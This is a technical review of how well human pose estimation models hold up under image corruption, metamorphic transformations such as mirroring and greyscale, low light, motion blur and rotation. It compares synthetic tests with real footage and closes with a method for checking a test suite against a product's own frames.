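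These models do much better than HRNet. Averaging Wang and colleagues' scores over the same 13 corruptions gives the smaller HRNet an AP of 52.0, or 70% of its clean score. The comparison is rough, because *SDPose* tested only severity 3 and used different code, but these differences are unlikely to explain a gap of 18 points.

Corruption reduced accuracy much more for faces than for bodies. On clean images, Sapiens-2B was most accurate on faces, at 91.2 AP, but this fell to 58.0 under corruption, while its body score fell only from 79.2 to 67.9. *SDPose* did better on corrupted faces, at 62.8, and slightly worse on hands and feet. Applications that read facial expressions or sign language therefore need separate face and hand scores, since a body score of 70 could hide a serious problem.

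The more robust models are also slow. *SDPose* reports speeds of 8 frames per second for Sapiens-2B and 200 for ViTPose-H, which takes a much smaller input. Neither figure includes the time taken to detect people.

*SDPose* reports only an overall score across its corruptions, so its results can't show whether motion blur is still the worst. It may be, since the largest model from Ma and colleagues had improved least on motion blur.

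*Sapiens2* (2026) has since introduced a larger successor to Sapiens. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (2026) reports clean COCO scores from 57.2 AP for its smallest pose model to 71.6 for its largest, up from 50.0 and 69.5 for YOLO11. There seem to be no published corruption scores for these models or for RTMW, a fast whole-body estimator.

*YOLO Object Detectors for Robotics* (2026) offers a hint from object detection. It reports that YOLO detectors trained on COCO cope better with overall lighting changes than with strong blur and noise, and that the smallest models are the least robust. Both findings match the older pose results. However, detectors trained on a custom dataset handled blur better and lighting changes worse, so the training images can also change the ranking of corruptions.

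The same study found that YOLO's detections on noisy images improved when the images were first shrunk with area interpolation, which averages all the pixels it merges. YOLO normally shrinks images with bilinear interpolation, which lets more of the noise through. A pose tester can try area interpolation without retraining anything.

In *Improving the Robustness of 3D Human Pose Estimation*, Hoang, Zehni and colleagues (2024) created two corrupted video datasets, Human3.6M-C and HumanEva-I-C. The datasets cover temporary occlusion, motion blur and pixel noise, and are used to test networks that turn a sequence of 2D keypoints into a 3D skeleton.

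The two pose benchmarks called COCO-C share their name with an older object detection benchmark, which *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) describes. The older benchmark applies ImageNet-C's corruptions to COCO at every severity level, and its code includes 19 corruption types. In newer results, a COCO-C score for a YOLO model may therefore measure the accuracy of bounding boxes around objects, not keypoints.

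## Results from metamorphic tests

Most of the evidence on rotation, stretching and mirroring comes from one study of one model. In *Metamorphic Testing for Pose Estimation Systems*, Duran and colleagues ran MediaPipe Holistic on 835 film stills from FLIC and on 55,775 frames of signed weather forecasts from PHOENIX. The PHOENIX frames are easier because the signers wear plain black clothes and stand in front of a plain background, always at about the same distance from the camera. The FLIC stills vary widely in lighting and often show several people.

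### How many images failed

The table gives the percentage of images that broke at least one rule, judged on the body keypoints. The restricted set has 19 rules, and the last two columns cover only greyscale and left–right mirroring.

| Threshold | FLIC, 122 rules | PHOENIX, 122 rules | FLIC, 19 rules | PHOENIX, 19 rules | FLIC, 2 rules | PHOENIX, 2 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 99.8 | 100 | 99.4 | 99.98 | 80.0 | 10.4 |
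| 0.1 | 99.8 | 100 | 99.4 | 61.1 | 51.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.2 | 99.8 | 100 | 99.4 | 36.7 | 43.1 | 0.01 |
| 0.3 | 99.8 | 100 | 92.3 | 25.1 | 41.7 | 0.01 |
| 1.0 | 93.3 | 68.1 | 61.4 | 11.7 | 40.1 | 0.01 |
| Lost detections only | 83.5 | 66.3 | 42.9 | 9.6 | 27.2 | 0.01 |

The first two columns are nearly useless because almost every image fails at any threshold up to 0.3, but the last two are more informative. On the same model, the same two rules flagged 43% of the film stills at a threshold of 0.2 and about six of the 55,775 sign language frames. A tester who used only the sign language frames, which come from weather forecasts, would conclude that MediaPipe doesn't depend on colour.

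Pose estimation is hard on some stills. At a threshold of 0.2, a quarter of the stills broke more than 30 of the 122 rules, while only one of the sign language frames did.

### Lost people and switched people

A violation on FLIC is rarely a matter of keypoints drifting a little. Duran and colleagues give the results for greyscale and for the mirror at each threshold, and subtracting one threshold's share from another's splits the violations by size:

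| What happened | Mirror | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|
| MediaPipe found a person in only one of the two images | 4.0% | 24.9% |
| Found in both, median error of at least one shoulder width | 8.1% | 10.2% |
| Found in both, median error from 0.2 to 1 shoulder width | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| All violations at 0.2 | 15.5% | 38.5% |

An error of more than a shoulder width on half of the keypoints is too large to be ordinary imprecision. The most likely cause is that MediaPipe, which returns only one person, picked a different actor in the altered copy. Testers measuring keypoint accuracy should crop each still to one person first.

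In the comparison with human labels, greyscale made MediaPipe lose the person in 23.8% of the stills and find someone it had missed before in 1.1%. With mirroring, the figures were 1.7% and 2.3%. Mirroring's losses and gains are about equal, as one would expect if these people were on the edge of detection anyway. Greyscale makes detection worse on this footage. Film scenes are often dim, and perhaps colour separates a face from the background there, though the study didn't test this.

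*Ariadne's Thread of LipSync* (2026), a study of detecting faked lip movements, found a similar pattern for faces. It ran MediaPipe's face model on 19,834 video frames with seven kinds of damage at their strongest level. The model failed to return face keypoints on 6% of undamaged frames and on 34.7% of frames with Gaussian noise, the most harmful kind. Changes in colour saturation were the second most harmful, ahead of blur and pixelation. The failure rate stayed below 9% for JPEG compression, lower contrast and covered blocks.

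### Comparison with human labels

Of the two datasets, only FLIC has labelled keypoints, 11 per image. MediaPipe was wrong on 23.4% of the original FLIC images when scored against these labels at a threshold of 0.2. The next table compares those failures with the failures in the metamorphic tests.

| Rules | Stills flagged | Flagged and wrong against the labels | Share of flagged stills that were wrong | Share of wrong stills that were flagged |
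|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror | 15.5% | 10.8% | 70% | 46% |
| Greyscale | 38.5% | 13.8% | 36% | 59% |
| Restricted set | 99.4% | 22.8% | 23% | 97% |
| Full set | 99.7% | 23.1% | 23% | 99% |

Duran and colleagues conclude that their method finds more and larger failures than labelled testing. Their count is correct, but the metamorphic test gets 19 or 122 attempts per image, while the labelled test gets one. The extra failures are real, because if MediaPipe is right on the original and wrong on the transformed copy, it has failed on the copy.

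A tester may instead want to know which images in an unlabelled collection the model already gets wrong. The large sets don't help with this, because the model is wrong on 23% of the stills they flag, the same share as in all stills. The mirror rule alone does three times better than chance, which agrees with Yang and Patras's older finding that mirror error rises with true error.

Raising the threshold from 0.3 to 1.0 only lowers the labelled failure rate from 20.4% to 19.6%, so nearly all of those failures are either missed people or errors larger than a shoulder width. The labels also have a weakness, because MediaPipe may have located another actor correctly and still been counted as wrong.

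### Failure rates for single rules

Duran and colleagues report how much the rules in the restricted set overlap at a threshold of 0.2. They don't give a failure rate for each rule, but the rates can be calculated from these overlaps.

Of the stills that broke the mirror rule, 70% also broke the greyscale rule. Of the stills that broke the greyscale rule, 28% also broke the mirror rule. Both percentages describe the same group of stills, the ones that broke both rules:

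0.70 × (mirror rate) = 0.28 × (greyscale rate)

The mirror rate is 15.5%, so the greyscale rate is 15.5 × 0.70 / 0.28 = 38.8%. Direct comparison with labels gives 38.5%, so the method is accurate to within rounding.

The paper explains the overlaps between rules in two conflicting ways. In the verbal definition, rule A subsumes rule B if A catches every image that B catches, which implies dividing by the number of images B catches, but the printed formula divides by the number A catches. The reported overlaps must come from the formula, because under the verbal definition greyscale would have failed on only 15.5 × 0.28 / 0.70 = 6.2% of the stills.

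The rates below are calculated in the same way and don't appear in the paper.

| Rule on FLIC | Share of mirror failures that also broke it | Share of its failures that also broke the mirror rule | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation by 10° | 0.98 | 0.15 | nearly 100% |
| Rotation labelled 0.5° | 0.88 | 0.23 | 59% |
| Width × 0.6 | 0.79 | 0.21 | 58% |
| Greyscale | 0.70 | 0.28 | 39% |
| Motion blur, 11 px, 0° | 0.67 | 0.46 | 23% |
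| Resolution × 0.2 | 0.66 | 0.47 | 22% |
| Motion blur, 11 px, 100° | 0.66 | 0.48 | 21% |
| Height × 1.25 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 21% |
| Width × 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 20% |
| Left–right mirror | – | – | 15.5% |
| Background colours shifted | 0.49 | 0.55 | 14% |
| Gamma 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 13% |
| Hair colour shifted | 0.35 | 0.63 | 9% |
| Brightness (20, 0.8) | 0.35 | 0.71 | 7–8% |
| Resolution × 0.7 | 0.31 | 0.78 | 6% |
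| Three bilateral filters | 0.16 to 0.42 | 0.73 to 0.95 | 3–9% |

The overlaps have only two decimals, so a calculated rate can be off by about one percentage point, and by more for rotation. For 10° rotation, the calculation gives 101%, with a possible range of 97.5% to 105%. Since all 19 rules together flagged 99.4% of the stills, the true rate lies between 97.5% and 99.4%.

Apart from rotation, the order is unsurprising. Mild lighting changes do little, and the longest blur and the strongest reduction in resolution each break about a fifth of the stills. Greyscale breaks more than either, which no labelled pose benchmark could have shown because none includes it. The list doesn't rank the transformations in general, because their strengths differ too much. For example, an 11-pixel blur is short for an actor who fills a film frame, while narrowing a picture to 60% of its width is drastic.

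### The rotation result is doubtful

The 10° rotation rule failed on nearly every film still in FLIC but on none of the 55,775 sign language frames in PHOENIX. The FLIC failures are unexpected, because MediaPipe's body model turns people upright before locating their keypoints, so a 10° tilt should have little effect.

The size of the errors is odd as well. At a threshold of 1.0, all 19 rules together flagged 61.4% of the stills. At least 36% of the stills must therefore have broken the 10° rule with an error between 0.2 and 1 shoulder width. Only 3.4% had errors of that size under the mirror rule. These moderate errors are so common that they look more like the result of a steady offset in the expected positions than of a model losing people or switching between them.

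The coordinate mistake described under rotation, where the tester turns fractions of the frame as if the frame were square, is too small to explain the split between datasets. Its effect does depend on the frame's shape, and FLIC's frames are 720 × 480 pixels while PHOENIX's are 210 × 260. But at 10° on a FLIC frame, it moves an expected keypoint sideways by only 0.087 of the keypoint's vertical distance from the centre. For half of the keypoints to move by 0.2 shoulder widths, they would have to lie more than about 2.3 shoulder widths above or below the centre, and in a waist-up shot most keypoints don't.

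Rotating the expected keypoints in the wrong direction would be an error large enough to cause violations, because it misplaces each keypoint by 0.35 of its distance from the centre. But that mistake should have produced violations on PHOENIX too, and there are none.

The size of the smaller rotation is also unclear, because the overlap chart gives 0.5° but the list of settings starts at 5°. If 0.5° is right, a keypoint two shoulder widths from the centre moves by less than 0.02 shoulder widths, so an error in the rotation formula could not make 59% of the stills fail. If the label should say 5°, failures rise from 59% at 5° to nearly all at 10°, as they would with either a faulty mapping or a real weakness. The rule count noted earlier favours 0.5°.

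Duran and colleagues report that they inspected their implementation and checked each step by hand, so a fault in the mapping is unproven, as is a weakness in MediaPipe. Drawing the expected keypoints on ten rotated stills would probably show which is responsible. Until someone does this, the rotation rates shouldn't count as evidence about the model. The 99.4% total for the restricted set on FLIC is also suspect, because it depends so heavily on this rule.

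### Longer blur and other directions

The study also tabulates overlaps for all the motion blur settings, so the same arithmetic gives their failure rates on FLIC:

| Blur length | Direction 0° | Direction 100° |
|---|---|---|
| 5 px | 9% | 9% |
| 7 px | 12% | 11% |
| 9 px | 18% | 15% |
| 11 px | 23% | 21% |

Failures rise steadily with blur length, but some stills that fail with a shorter blur pass with the longest. In the 0° direction, 8% of the stills that failed at 5 pixels passed at 11 pixels, or about six stills out of 835. At 100° the figure is 12%, or about nine stills.

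Testing two blur directions at one length finds more failures than testing two lengths in one direction. Of the stills that failed with an 11-pixel blur at 0°, 38% passed with the same length at 100°. Testing both directions raises the share of flagged stills from 23% to about 30%, or some 60 extra stills.

### Sign language frames

On PHOENIX, the restricted set flagged 36.7% of the frames at a threshold of 0.2, and almost all of that comes from a single rule. The overlaps here involve so few frames that they practically give the counts away. Greyscale's are all multiples of 0.2, which suggests five frames, and the mirror's are all 0 or 1, which suggests one. Together they make the six frames that the 0.01% implies. Working outwards from these small groups gives rough counts for the rest:

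| Rule on PHOENIX | Frames that broke it, of 55,775 |
|---|---|
| Width × 0.6 | about 20,000 |
| Resolution × 0.2 | about 300 |
| Height × 1.25 | under 200 |
| Width × 0.8 | under 200 |
| Motion blur, 11 px, 0° | about 70 |
| Motion blur, 11 px, 100° | about 33 |
| Greyscale | 5 |
| Left–right mirror | 1 |
| Rotation by 10° | 0 |

Without the test that narrows the picture to 60% of its width, at most about 1.5% of the frames would have failed. Narrowing to 80% is nearly harmless, so MediaPipe's limit on this footage lies somewhere between 60% and 80%. At 60%, the model did not detect the signer in at least 8% of the frames. Some of the remaining effect may come from dividing errors by the squeezed shoulder width. Few video systems squeeze a picture that far, so the 36.7% failure rate is a poor guide to how MediaPipe would perform on a sign language service.

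The body keypoints give a misleadingly good impression, though, and the hands do much worse:

| Rule | Hand | Violations at 0.2 | Hand found in only one image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror | Left | 16.2% | 7.9% |
| Mirror | Right | 17.9% | 11.6% |
| Greyscale | Left | 17.4% | 9.5% |
| Greyscale | Right | 20.2% | 13.5% |

The hand test is stricter than the body test, since a threshold of 0.2 allows about 2 cm on a hand compared with 8 cm on a body. This strictness doesn't explain the lost hands, which account for between half and two thirds of the violations. Removing colour changed whether MediaPipe found the right hand in about one frame in seven. Some of these hands may be half hidden or at the edge of the frame, but a sign language recogniser still needs them.

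### Hand models under gamma and blur

In 2023, Pu and colleagues tested four hand models as three systems. MediaPipe Hands and NSRM ran on their own, while BodyHands, which finds hands, ran together with OpenPose, which places the keypoints, because each covers only half of the task. Each test on altered images used 3,000 images from FreiHand and 3,000 from Panoptic, with one bare hand per image.

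Recall here is measured against the datasets' labels and counts a hand as missed only if the system returned nothing for it. A badly misplaced hand lowers precision instead. NSRM assumes that every picture contains a hand and always returns one, so its recall on the clean images was 100% regardless of how accurately it placed the hands.

| System | Clean recall, FreiHand | Clean recall, Panoptic | Gamma | Motion blur |
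|---|---|---|---|---|
| MediaPipe Hands | 95% | 74% | Fairly stable on FreiHand | Diagonal blur worst: at least 50% of hands missed |
| BodyHands and OpenPose | 80% | 82% | Recall down by more than 39% at γ = 0.2 | Diagonal blur worst: more than 80% missed |
| NSRM | 100% | 100% | More than half of hands wrong at γ = 5 | Precision fluctuates |

The missed hands include those the systems already missed on clean images. MediaPipe Hands' recall on clean images averaged about 85% over the two datasets, so diagonal blur lowered it by at least 35 percentage points. For BodyHands and OpenPose, the drop was more than 60 points. The diagonal direction may not be the cause, because the diagonal smear was also the longest, as noted under blur.

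Precision stayed above 87% under blur for MediaPipe Hands and the BodyHands pair, so the hands they returned were usually in the right place. An application built on either would have gaps where hands were missed, which it can detect and fill from neighbouring frames. NSRM would instead give it confident but wrong predictions, which are harder to notice.

Covering joints with black circles had a similar effect. Hiding the thumb reduced MediaPipe Hands' recall by roughly 20% on FreiHand and 40% on Panoptic. Even with all 21 joints covered, MediaPipe Hands and the BodyHands pair kept a precision above 40%, presumably because a typical hand shape in the right area is often close enough to count as correct. A system can therefore produce consistent outputs for two pictures even when one of those outputs is a guess.

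A labelled test from October 2026 suggests that MediaPipe's profile has changed little. In *VERA-Hand*, Benitez-Garcia and Takahashi (2026) manually checked 10,690 hands in real gesture videos and compared six estimators. MediaPipe Hands placed keypoints most accurately on the hands it found, but WiLoR was best at finding them. In more than 85% of frames, Sapiens2 predicted a second hand, labelled as the opposite one, on top of the only hand in view. A metamorphic test could easily miss this fault, because if it occurs in both the original and the altered picture, the two outputs match and the pair passes.

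## Whether synthetic transformations predict failures on real footage

Each transformation changes one property of an image, but filming in a dim room changes several at once. The camera amplifies the weak signal, which makes noise visible, and often keeps the shutter open longer, which blurs moving hands. A pose estimator that works on artificially darkened images may therefore still fail on footage shot in dim light.

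The most general evidence comes from a related task, semantic segmentation, in which a network assigns every pixel of a street scene to a category such as road or pedestrian. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) compared models' scores on synthetic corruptions at severity 3 with their scores on ACDC, a set of street photographs taken at night and in fog, rain and snow. Models' average scores on the synthetic images correlated very strongly with their scores on the real ones. This supports using a synthetic average to rank models, but it doesn't show that scores fall by the same amount on synthetic and real images, or that one corruption, such as darkening, can stand in for its real counterpart. There seems to be no comparable study of pose estimation, so the evidence there comes from separate studies of each condition.

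### Low light

A camera sensor counts the electrons that light releases in each pixel. The count varies randomly by about the square root of its average, which is called shot noise, and the electronics add a small readout error. Suppose a white pixel in the example photograph collects 20,000 electrons. A pixel on the grey sleeve then collects about 1,000, and one on the wall behind it about 1,600. The table compares real darkness with software darkening, ignoring the readout error.

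| Picture | Sleeve | Wall | Difference | Noise on the wall | Difference ÷ noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal light | 1,000 | 1,600 | 600 | 40 | 15 |
| Normal light, then darkened 100 times in software | 10 | 16 | 6 | 0.4 | 15 |
| A hundredth of the light | 10 | 16 | 6 | 4 | 1.5 |
| A hundredth of the light, then brightened 100 times | 1,000 | 1,600 | 600 | 400 | 1.5 |

Darkening an image in software shrinks the noise along with the picture, so a sleeve still stands out from its background until rounding gives both the same pixel value. In real darkness, noise nearly hides the sleeve, and brightening the picture afterwards amplifies the noise as well as the sleeve. Gamma adjustment, like software darkening, adds no noise.

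A more realistic test simulates the sensor:

v′ = (Poisson(r·N·v) + Normal(0, s²)) / (r·N)

v is the pixel's brightness from 0 to 1 after the tester undoes the file's brightness curve, N is the number of electrons in a white pixel, r is the share of the light that remains, and s is the readout noise in electrons. Dividing by r brightens the picture again, as a phone or webcam does automatically, while dividing by N alone imitates a camera with fixed settings.

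Pais, Faccio and colleagues (2026), in *Making the Discrete Continuous*, measured how much these details matter for detecting people. They paired people in well-lit photographs with people of similar size in real dark ones, darkened each well-lit person to match their partner, and ran the same detector on every version. They scored it by average precision for the person's box, from 0 to 1.

| Version | Score |
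|---|---|
| Darkened only | 0.26 |
| Darkened, then amplified like the real dark photograph | 0.33 |
| Darkened with sensor noise, then amplified | 0.31 |
| Real dark photographs | 0.30 |

Plain darkening underestimated the detector's performance on real dark images, and amplification without noise slightly overestimated it. Amplification with noise came closest, but the two amplified versions differed little, so amplification mattered more than noise. That may not hold for a pose model trained on clean photographs, because this detector was trained on raw sensor images from varied conditions, probably including dark ones.

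*Human Pose Estimation in Extremely Low-Light Conditions* (Lee, Rim and colleagues, 2023) introduces ExLPose, the main real-world test for pose. Its images come from a special camera in which a beam splitter sends the same view to two sensors, and a filter in front of one sensor blocks 99% of the light. Annotators marked 14 joints per person on the bright picture, and the labels also fit the dark one because the two line up. The dataset has 2,556 pairs. For many of them, the team also cut the exposure time by up to 12 times and amplified only the bright picture to compensate. The dark pictures therefore received between 100 and 1,200 times less light than a normal exposure, and their average pixel value is 2 out of 255.

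With human-labelled person boxes, a network trained only on the bright pictures scored 68.8 AP on bright test pictures. On the dark ones it scored 23.5 for the least dark third, 7.5 for the middle third and 1.1 for the darkest. The average over all dark pictures fell from 11.5 to 6.7 when a detector had to find the people first.

Even a dark filter isn't quite the same as night, because it dims daylight evenly, whereas a night street has lamps and deep shadows. Lee and colleagues therefore also took 360 photographs at night with two ordinary cameras, which *Domain-Adaptive 2D Human Pose Estimation via Dual Teachers in Extremely Low-Light Conditions* (2024) considers the more objective test. *UDAPose* (2026) notes that the filtered pictures may not fully represent real low light, though they capture useful noise and lighting patterns.

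Of the eight systems that Lee and colleagues ran on both sets, the best and the worst were the same each time, but some of the others changed places:

| System | Filtered daylight, AP | Real night, AP |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues' method | 32.7 | 35.2 |
| Trained on bright and dark pictures, with brightening first | 26.6 | 30.7 |
| Trained on bright and dark pictures | 25.4 | 32.2 |
| Trained on dark pictures only | 24.6 | 23.8 |
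| Trained on bright pictures only | 11.5 | 15.4 |

Brightening the pictures first helped slightly on the filtered images and hurt slightly on real night photographs. On the filtered images, training on dark pictures alone did nearly as well as training on both dark and well-lit ones, but on the real night photographs it scored 8 points lower.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Low-Light Human Pose Estimation through Illumination-Texture Modulation*, tried to separate the effects of dimness and noise. Their method splits a picture into a coarse layer, which holds most of the lighting, and several layers of fine detail. It corrects the brightness of the coarse layer and removes noise from the others.

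| Added to the network | Dark pictures, AP | Bright pictures, AP |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.9 | 72.3 |
| Brightness correction | 40.3 | 76.6 |
| Noise removal | 41.0 | 77.0 |
| Both | 41.7 | 76.8 |

Noise removal helped about as much as brightness correction, which is consistent with the electron calculation. But each step also raised the score on bright pictures by more than 4 points, so much of the gain may have little to do with darkness. The full method still scored 35 points lower in the dark than in good light.

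Cao made the most direct comparison of synthetic and real darkness, running several of the same models on both. The synthetic pictures belong to FAB-Hard, a test set of difficult footage. Cao converted frames back to estimated raw sensor data, cut the light, added sensor noise and converted the result into an ordinary picture. A separate benchmark in the same paper uses this method with 10 to 50 times less light. The synthetic score below is the share of keypoints with an error of at most 5% of the length of the person's box, and the real scores are AP on ExLPose. FAB-L and FAB-H are Cao's own models, built on the larger SAM 3D Body.

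| Model | Synthetic dark | Real, mildest | Real, middle | Real, darkest | Bright pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAB-L | 76.6 | 66.9 | 49.1 | 34.0 | 86.0 |
| SAM 3D Body | 75.1 | 63.1 | 38.5 | 15.1 | 87.1 |
| FAB-H | 73.9 | 62.4 | 39.5 | 18.7 | 85.3 |
| ViTPose+-H | – | 39.9 | 13.2 | 2.0 | 89.2 |

FAB-L scored highest on both the synthetic test and the real pictures. The order of the models also matches in the mildest third of the real pictures, but in the two darker thirds SAM 3D Body drops behind FAB-H. The synthetic test makes the choice of model look unimportant, because FAB-L leads SAM 3D Body by only 1.5 points, compared with 19 on the darkest real pictures. The two scores have different scales, but much of the difference between the test results probably comes from the strength of the darkening, since ExLPose begins at 100 times less light.

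ViTPose+-H did best on the bright pictures and worst on the dark ones. It kept 45% of its bright score on the mildest third of the dark pictures and 2% on the darkest third. A related model, ViTPose-H, kept 76% of its score under the software darkening in Ma and colleagues' benchmark. That darkening was much milder and added no noise, so a good score on it is weak evidence that a model will work on real night footage.

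### Motion blur

Real blur is difficult to isolate because a blurred hand is also moving. Benitez-Garcia and Takahashi sorted the hands in their gesture videos into sharp, medium and blurry by motion and sharpness. They measured motion with optical flow, which estimates how far pixels move between frames, and sharpness with the variance of the Laplacian, a filter that responds to fine edges. A hand counted as blurry if its flow exceeded 13, or if its flow exceeded 6.5 and its sharpness was below 31. They set these limits by eye, and about 27% of the frames with hands were classed as blurry.

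The table shows each score on sharp hands and on blurry ones. The detection score drops for missed hands and false detections. Keypoint accuracy is the share of keypoints whose position error is at most 10% of the hand's size, for hands that the system found. The joint score counts a hand only if the system found it, correctly labelled it as left or right, and placed at least half of its keypoints within that margin.

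| System | Detection | Keypoint accuracy | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MediaPipe Hands | 0.94 → 0.81 | 0.65 → 0.45 | 0.49 → 0.27 |
| RTMPose hand model | 0.94 → 0.75 | 0.53 → 0.41 | 0.42 → 0.22 |
| RTMW whole-body | 0.97 → 0.88 | 0.63 → 0.46 | 0.57 → 0.39 |
| WiLoR | 0.99 → 0.97 | 0.52 → 0.40 | 0.51 → 0.31 |
| Sapiens2 | 0.67 → 0.66 | 0.55 → 0.41 | 0.41 → 0.29 |
| MediaPipe Holistic | 0.84 → 0.85 | 0.49 → 0.40 | 0.36 → 0.28 |

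Blur hardly affected detection for the last three systems, but it lowered keypoint accuracy for all six. It also changed the rankings. MediaPipe Hands placed keypoints most accurately on sharp hands, but RTMW was more accurate on blurry ones, and MediaPipe Hands fell from third to fifth on the joint score.

MediaPipe Holistic's low scores are partly due to how the systems were evaluated. Annotators started from its predictions, and the table leaves out the hands whose predictions needed almost no correction. This removes an unfair advantage, but also many hands that the system got right. With all hands included, its overall keypoint accuracy rises from 0.44 to 0.58.

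When Pu and colleagues added synthetic blur, MediaPipe Hands missed many hands but placed keypoints well on those it detected. In the real videos, its detection fell much less, but its keypoint accuracy fell by almost a third. The synthetic test seems to have overstated missed detections and understated keypoint errors, although the two studies used different images and Pu and colleagues' precision score was probably more lenient.

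Sorting real clips by blur can also mislead. *IMPose* (Ge, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes an annotation tool that carries a person's corrections forward through a video. Corrections stayed accurate for 34.0 frames on average in the blurriest third of the videos and 32.8 in the clearest third. Ge and colleagues point out that the groups also differ in motion and occlusion, so the comparison doesn't isolate blur. The same caution applies to the hand results, since fast gestures may involve different hand shapes from slow ones.

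Synthetic blur lets a tester compare the same scene with and without blur, but the effect depends heavily on the scenes chosen. Cao blurred three video datasets, scaling the blur to the same fraction of the image's longer side in each. FAB-L's average 3D joint error rose by 4 millimetres on one, 8 on another and 25 on the third. The rise may be largest on the third because people take up less of the frame there.

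A tester can get the advantages of both methods by filming at 240 frames per second and averaging seven neighbouring frames. The averaged image captures the real motion of each hand over an exposure of about 1/34 of a second, while the middle frame stays sharp enough to label. As in ExLPose, this produces two versions of the same moment. The scene must be well lit because each short exposure collects little light.

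### Unusual orientation

The difficult poses in FAB-Hard are real, and Cao selected them by properties such as torso tilt and sport, not by how badly a model did on them. The extreme poses include yoga, and the acrobatics category also covers martial arts. In the table, 3D error is the average joint error in millimetres, and 2D accuracy uses the same 5% tolerance as before. NLF-L is another 3D body estimator.

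| Model | Extreme poses, 3D error | Acrobatics, 3D error | Extreme poses, 2D accuracy | Acrobatics, 2D accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAB-L | 62.9 | 60.6 | 79.6% | 85.1% |
| SAM 3D Body | 68.6 | 69.2 | 78.3% | 82.9% |
| NLF-L | 52.8 | 101.3 | 68.5% | 77.4% |

NLF-L has the lowest 3D error on extreme poses and by far the highest on acrobatics. A single score for rotated photographs could not have predicted both results. Part of the difference may come from training data, because NLF-L was trained on one of the datasets from which the extreme poses were taken.

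Cao's tests of person detectors allow a rough comparison between rotated photographs and people who really are upside down. The standard YOLO11m detector scored about 62 AP on upright COCO photographs and 27 on the same photographs rotated by 180°. On yoga footage in which about a fifth of the people had their torso tilted past 90°, it found 95% of all the people. It therefore found at least three quarters of the inverted people, even if everyone it missed was inverted. The yoga footage is easier in other ways, and the share of people found is a looser measure than AP, but the rotated photographs clearly exaggerate the detector's difficulty with inverted people here.

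Training the detector on rotated, darkened and blurred copies, together with newly labelled footage, raised its score on the rotated photographs to 56 AP and cut the share of people it missed in synthetic darkness from 9% to 2%. However, its score on ordinary photographs fell by nearly 3 AP points, and it falsely detected a person in 11% of pictures without people, up from 4%.

### Do these keypoint errors change the final output?

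A violation matters only if it changes what the application does. In *Evaluation of Pose Estimation Systems for Sign Language Translation*, O'Brien, Sant and colleagues (2026) ran eight estimators on the PHOENIX weather forecasts and trained the same translation model on each estimator's keypoints. A higher BLEU score means that a translation's wording matches a reference more closely. A hand counts as missing if the estimator gives no usable position for at least half of its keypoints.

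| Estimator | BLEU | Signing frames with left / right hand missing |
|---|---|---|
| SDPose | 11.7 | 0% / 0% |
| Sapiens | 11.5 | 0% / 0% |
| AlphaPose | 11.3 | 0% / 0% |
| MMPose WholeBody | 10.9 | 0% / 0% |
| OpenPose | 10.6 | 8% / 4% |
| MediaPipe Holistic | 10.3 | 20% / 24% |
| SMPLest-X | 9.7 | 0% / 0% |
| OpenPifPaf | 9.4 | 68% / 59% |

The choice of estimator affects translation scores, and the gap between the best and worst estimators is larger than the spread between training runs, which was 0.2 to 0.4. Estimators that miss more hands tend to score lower, but SMPLest-X never omits a hand and still scores poorly because its hands are often rigid and wrong. It also had the least jitter on this footage, so smooth keypoints aren't necessarily useful for translation.

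These figures allow a rough estimate of how much the violations in the metamorphic tests would lower BLEU. Greyscale and mirroring changed whether MediaPipe found a given hand in 8% to 14% of PHOENIX frames. Between MediaPipe and OpenPifPaf, a missing-hand rate about 40 percentage points higher went with a BLEU score one point lower. At that ratio, an increase of 10 percentage points would lower BLEU by about 0.2, no more than the variation between training runs.

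That estimate could easily be too low. Each translation model was trained on keypoints with the same gaps as those in the test data, so it could adapt to them. A caller's dim room would produce gaps that weren't in the training data. The translations were also much worse than those of the best systems, which makes small losses hard to detect. A direct test would run the altered videos through an already trained translator and compare the text, but O'Brien and colleagues didn't do this. They also noticed that Sapiens seemed prone to errors on fast signing, which they left for future work.

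Sapiens may also look better in this test than in others. Benitez-Garcia and Takahashi found that the original Sapiens, like Sapiens2, predicts a false second hand, and that it does so in 14% of frames. This fault can't appear in footage where both hands are always visible.

Post-processing can remove some errors before they reach the application. Benitez-Garcia and Takahashi removed overlapping false hands and interpolated across gaps of up to three frames, which cut the number of gaps in MediaPipe Hands' output from 4,515 to 1,481. A tester whose product smooths keypoints over time should also score the smoothed output, because single-image tests will overstate the effect of brief gaps.

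### Checking a suite against one's own footage

A few hundred labelled frames are enough to check whether a suite resembles the footage that a product will receive.

1. Draw frames at equal intervals from many clips and people. When Benitez-Garcia and Takahashi kept only 10% of their frames this way, about 1,000, the order of the systems stayed the same. A failure that occurred in 0.07% of cases disappeared, however, so a small sample shows only common problems.
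2. Measure brightness, camera tilt and hand speed, and use them to pick about 100 easy frames and 100 frames for each difficult condition. Keep body sizes similar across the groups, as Pais and colleagues did.
3. Label the keypoints that the product uses, starting from the predictions of a model that isn't in the test. Experienced annotators in Ge and colleagues' study needed about 14 seconds per person to correct such predictions, which is about an hour and a half for 400 frames. A second person should check the labels. After two rounds of correction in the hand videos, independent reviewers still found something to fix in 7.7% of the frames they checked.
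4. Apply each transformation to the easy frames at the strength measured in the real ones. For darkness, match both the average brightness and the noise on a flat patch of wall.
5. Score the model on the easy frames, the altered easy frames and the real difficult frames.

The results for a video-call product might look like these made-up figures, which give the share of wrists within 4 cm of the label.

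| Condition | Easy frames | Easy frames, altered | Real difficult frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dim room | 94% | 92% | 81% |
| Fast hands | 94% | 70% | 78% |
| Tilted camera | 94% | 93% | 92% |

The darkness transformation misses most of the loss seen in real dim footage. The tester should first check whether the transformation adds sensor noise, and then whether the dim frames differ in some other way, such as longer exposures. The blur looks too harsh, but with 100 wrists in each group, a gap of 8 points could be chance, so it makes sense to label more frames before changing the kernel. The synthetic and real tilt results agree, so the suite can keep that transformation as it is.

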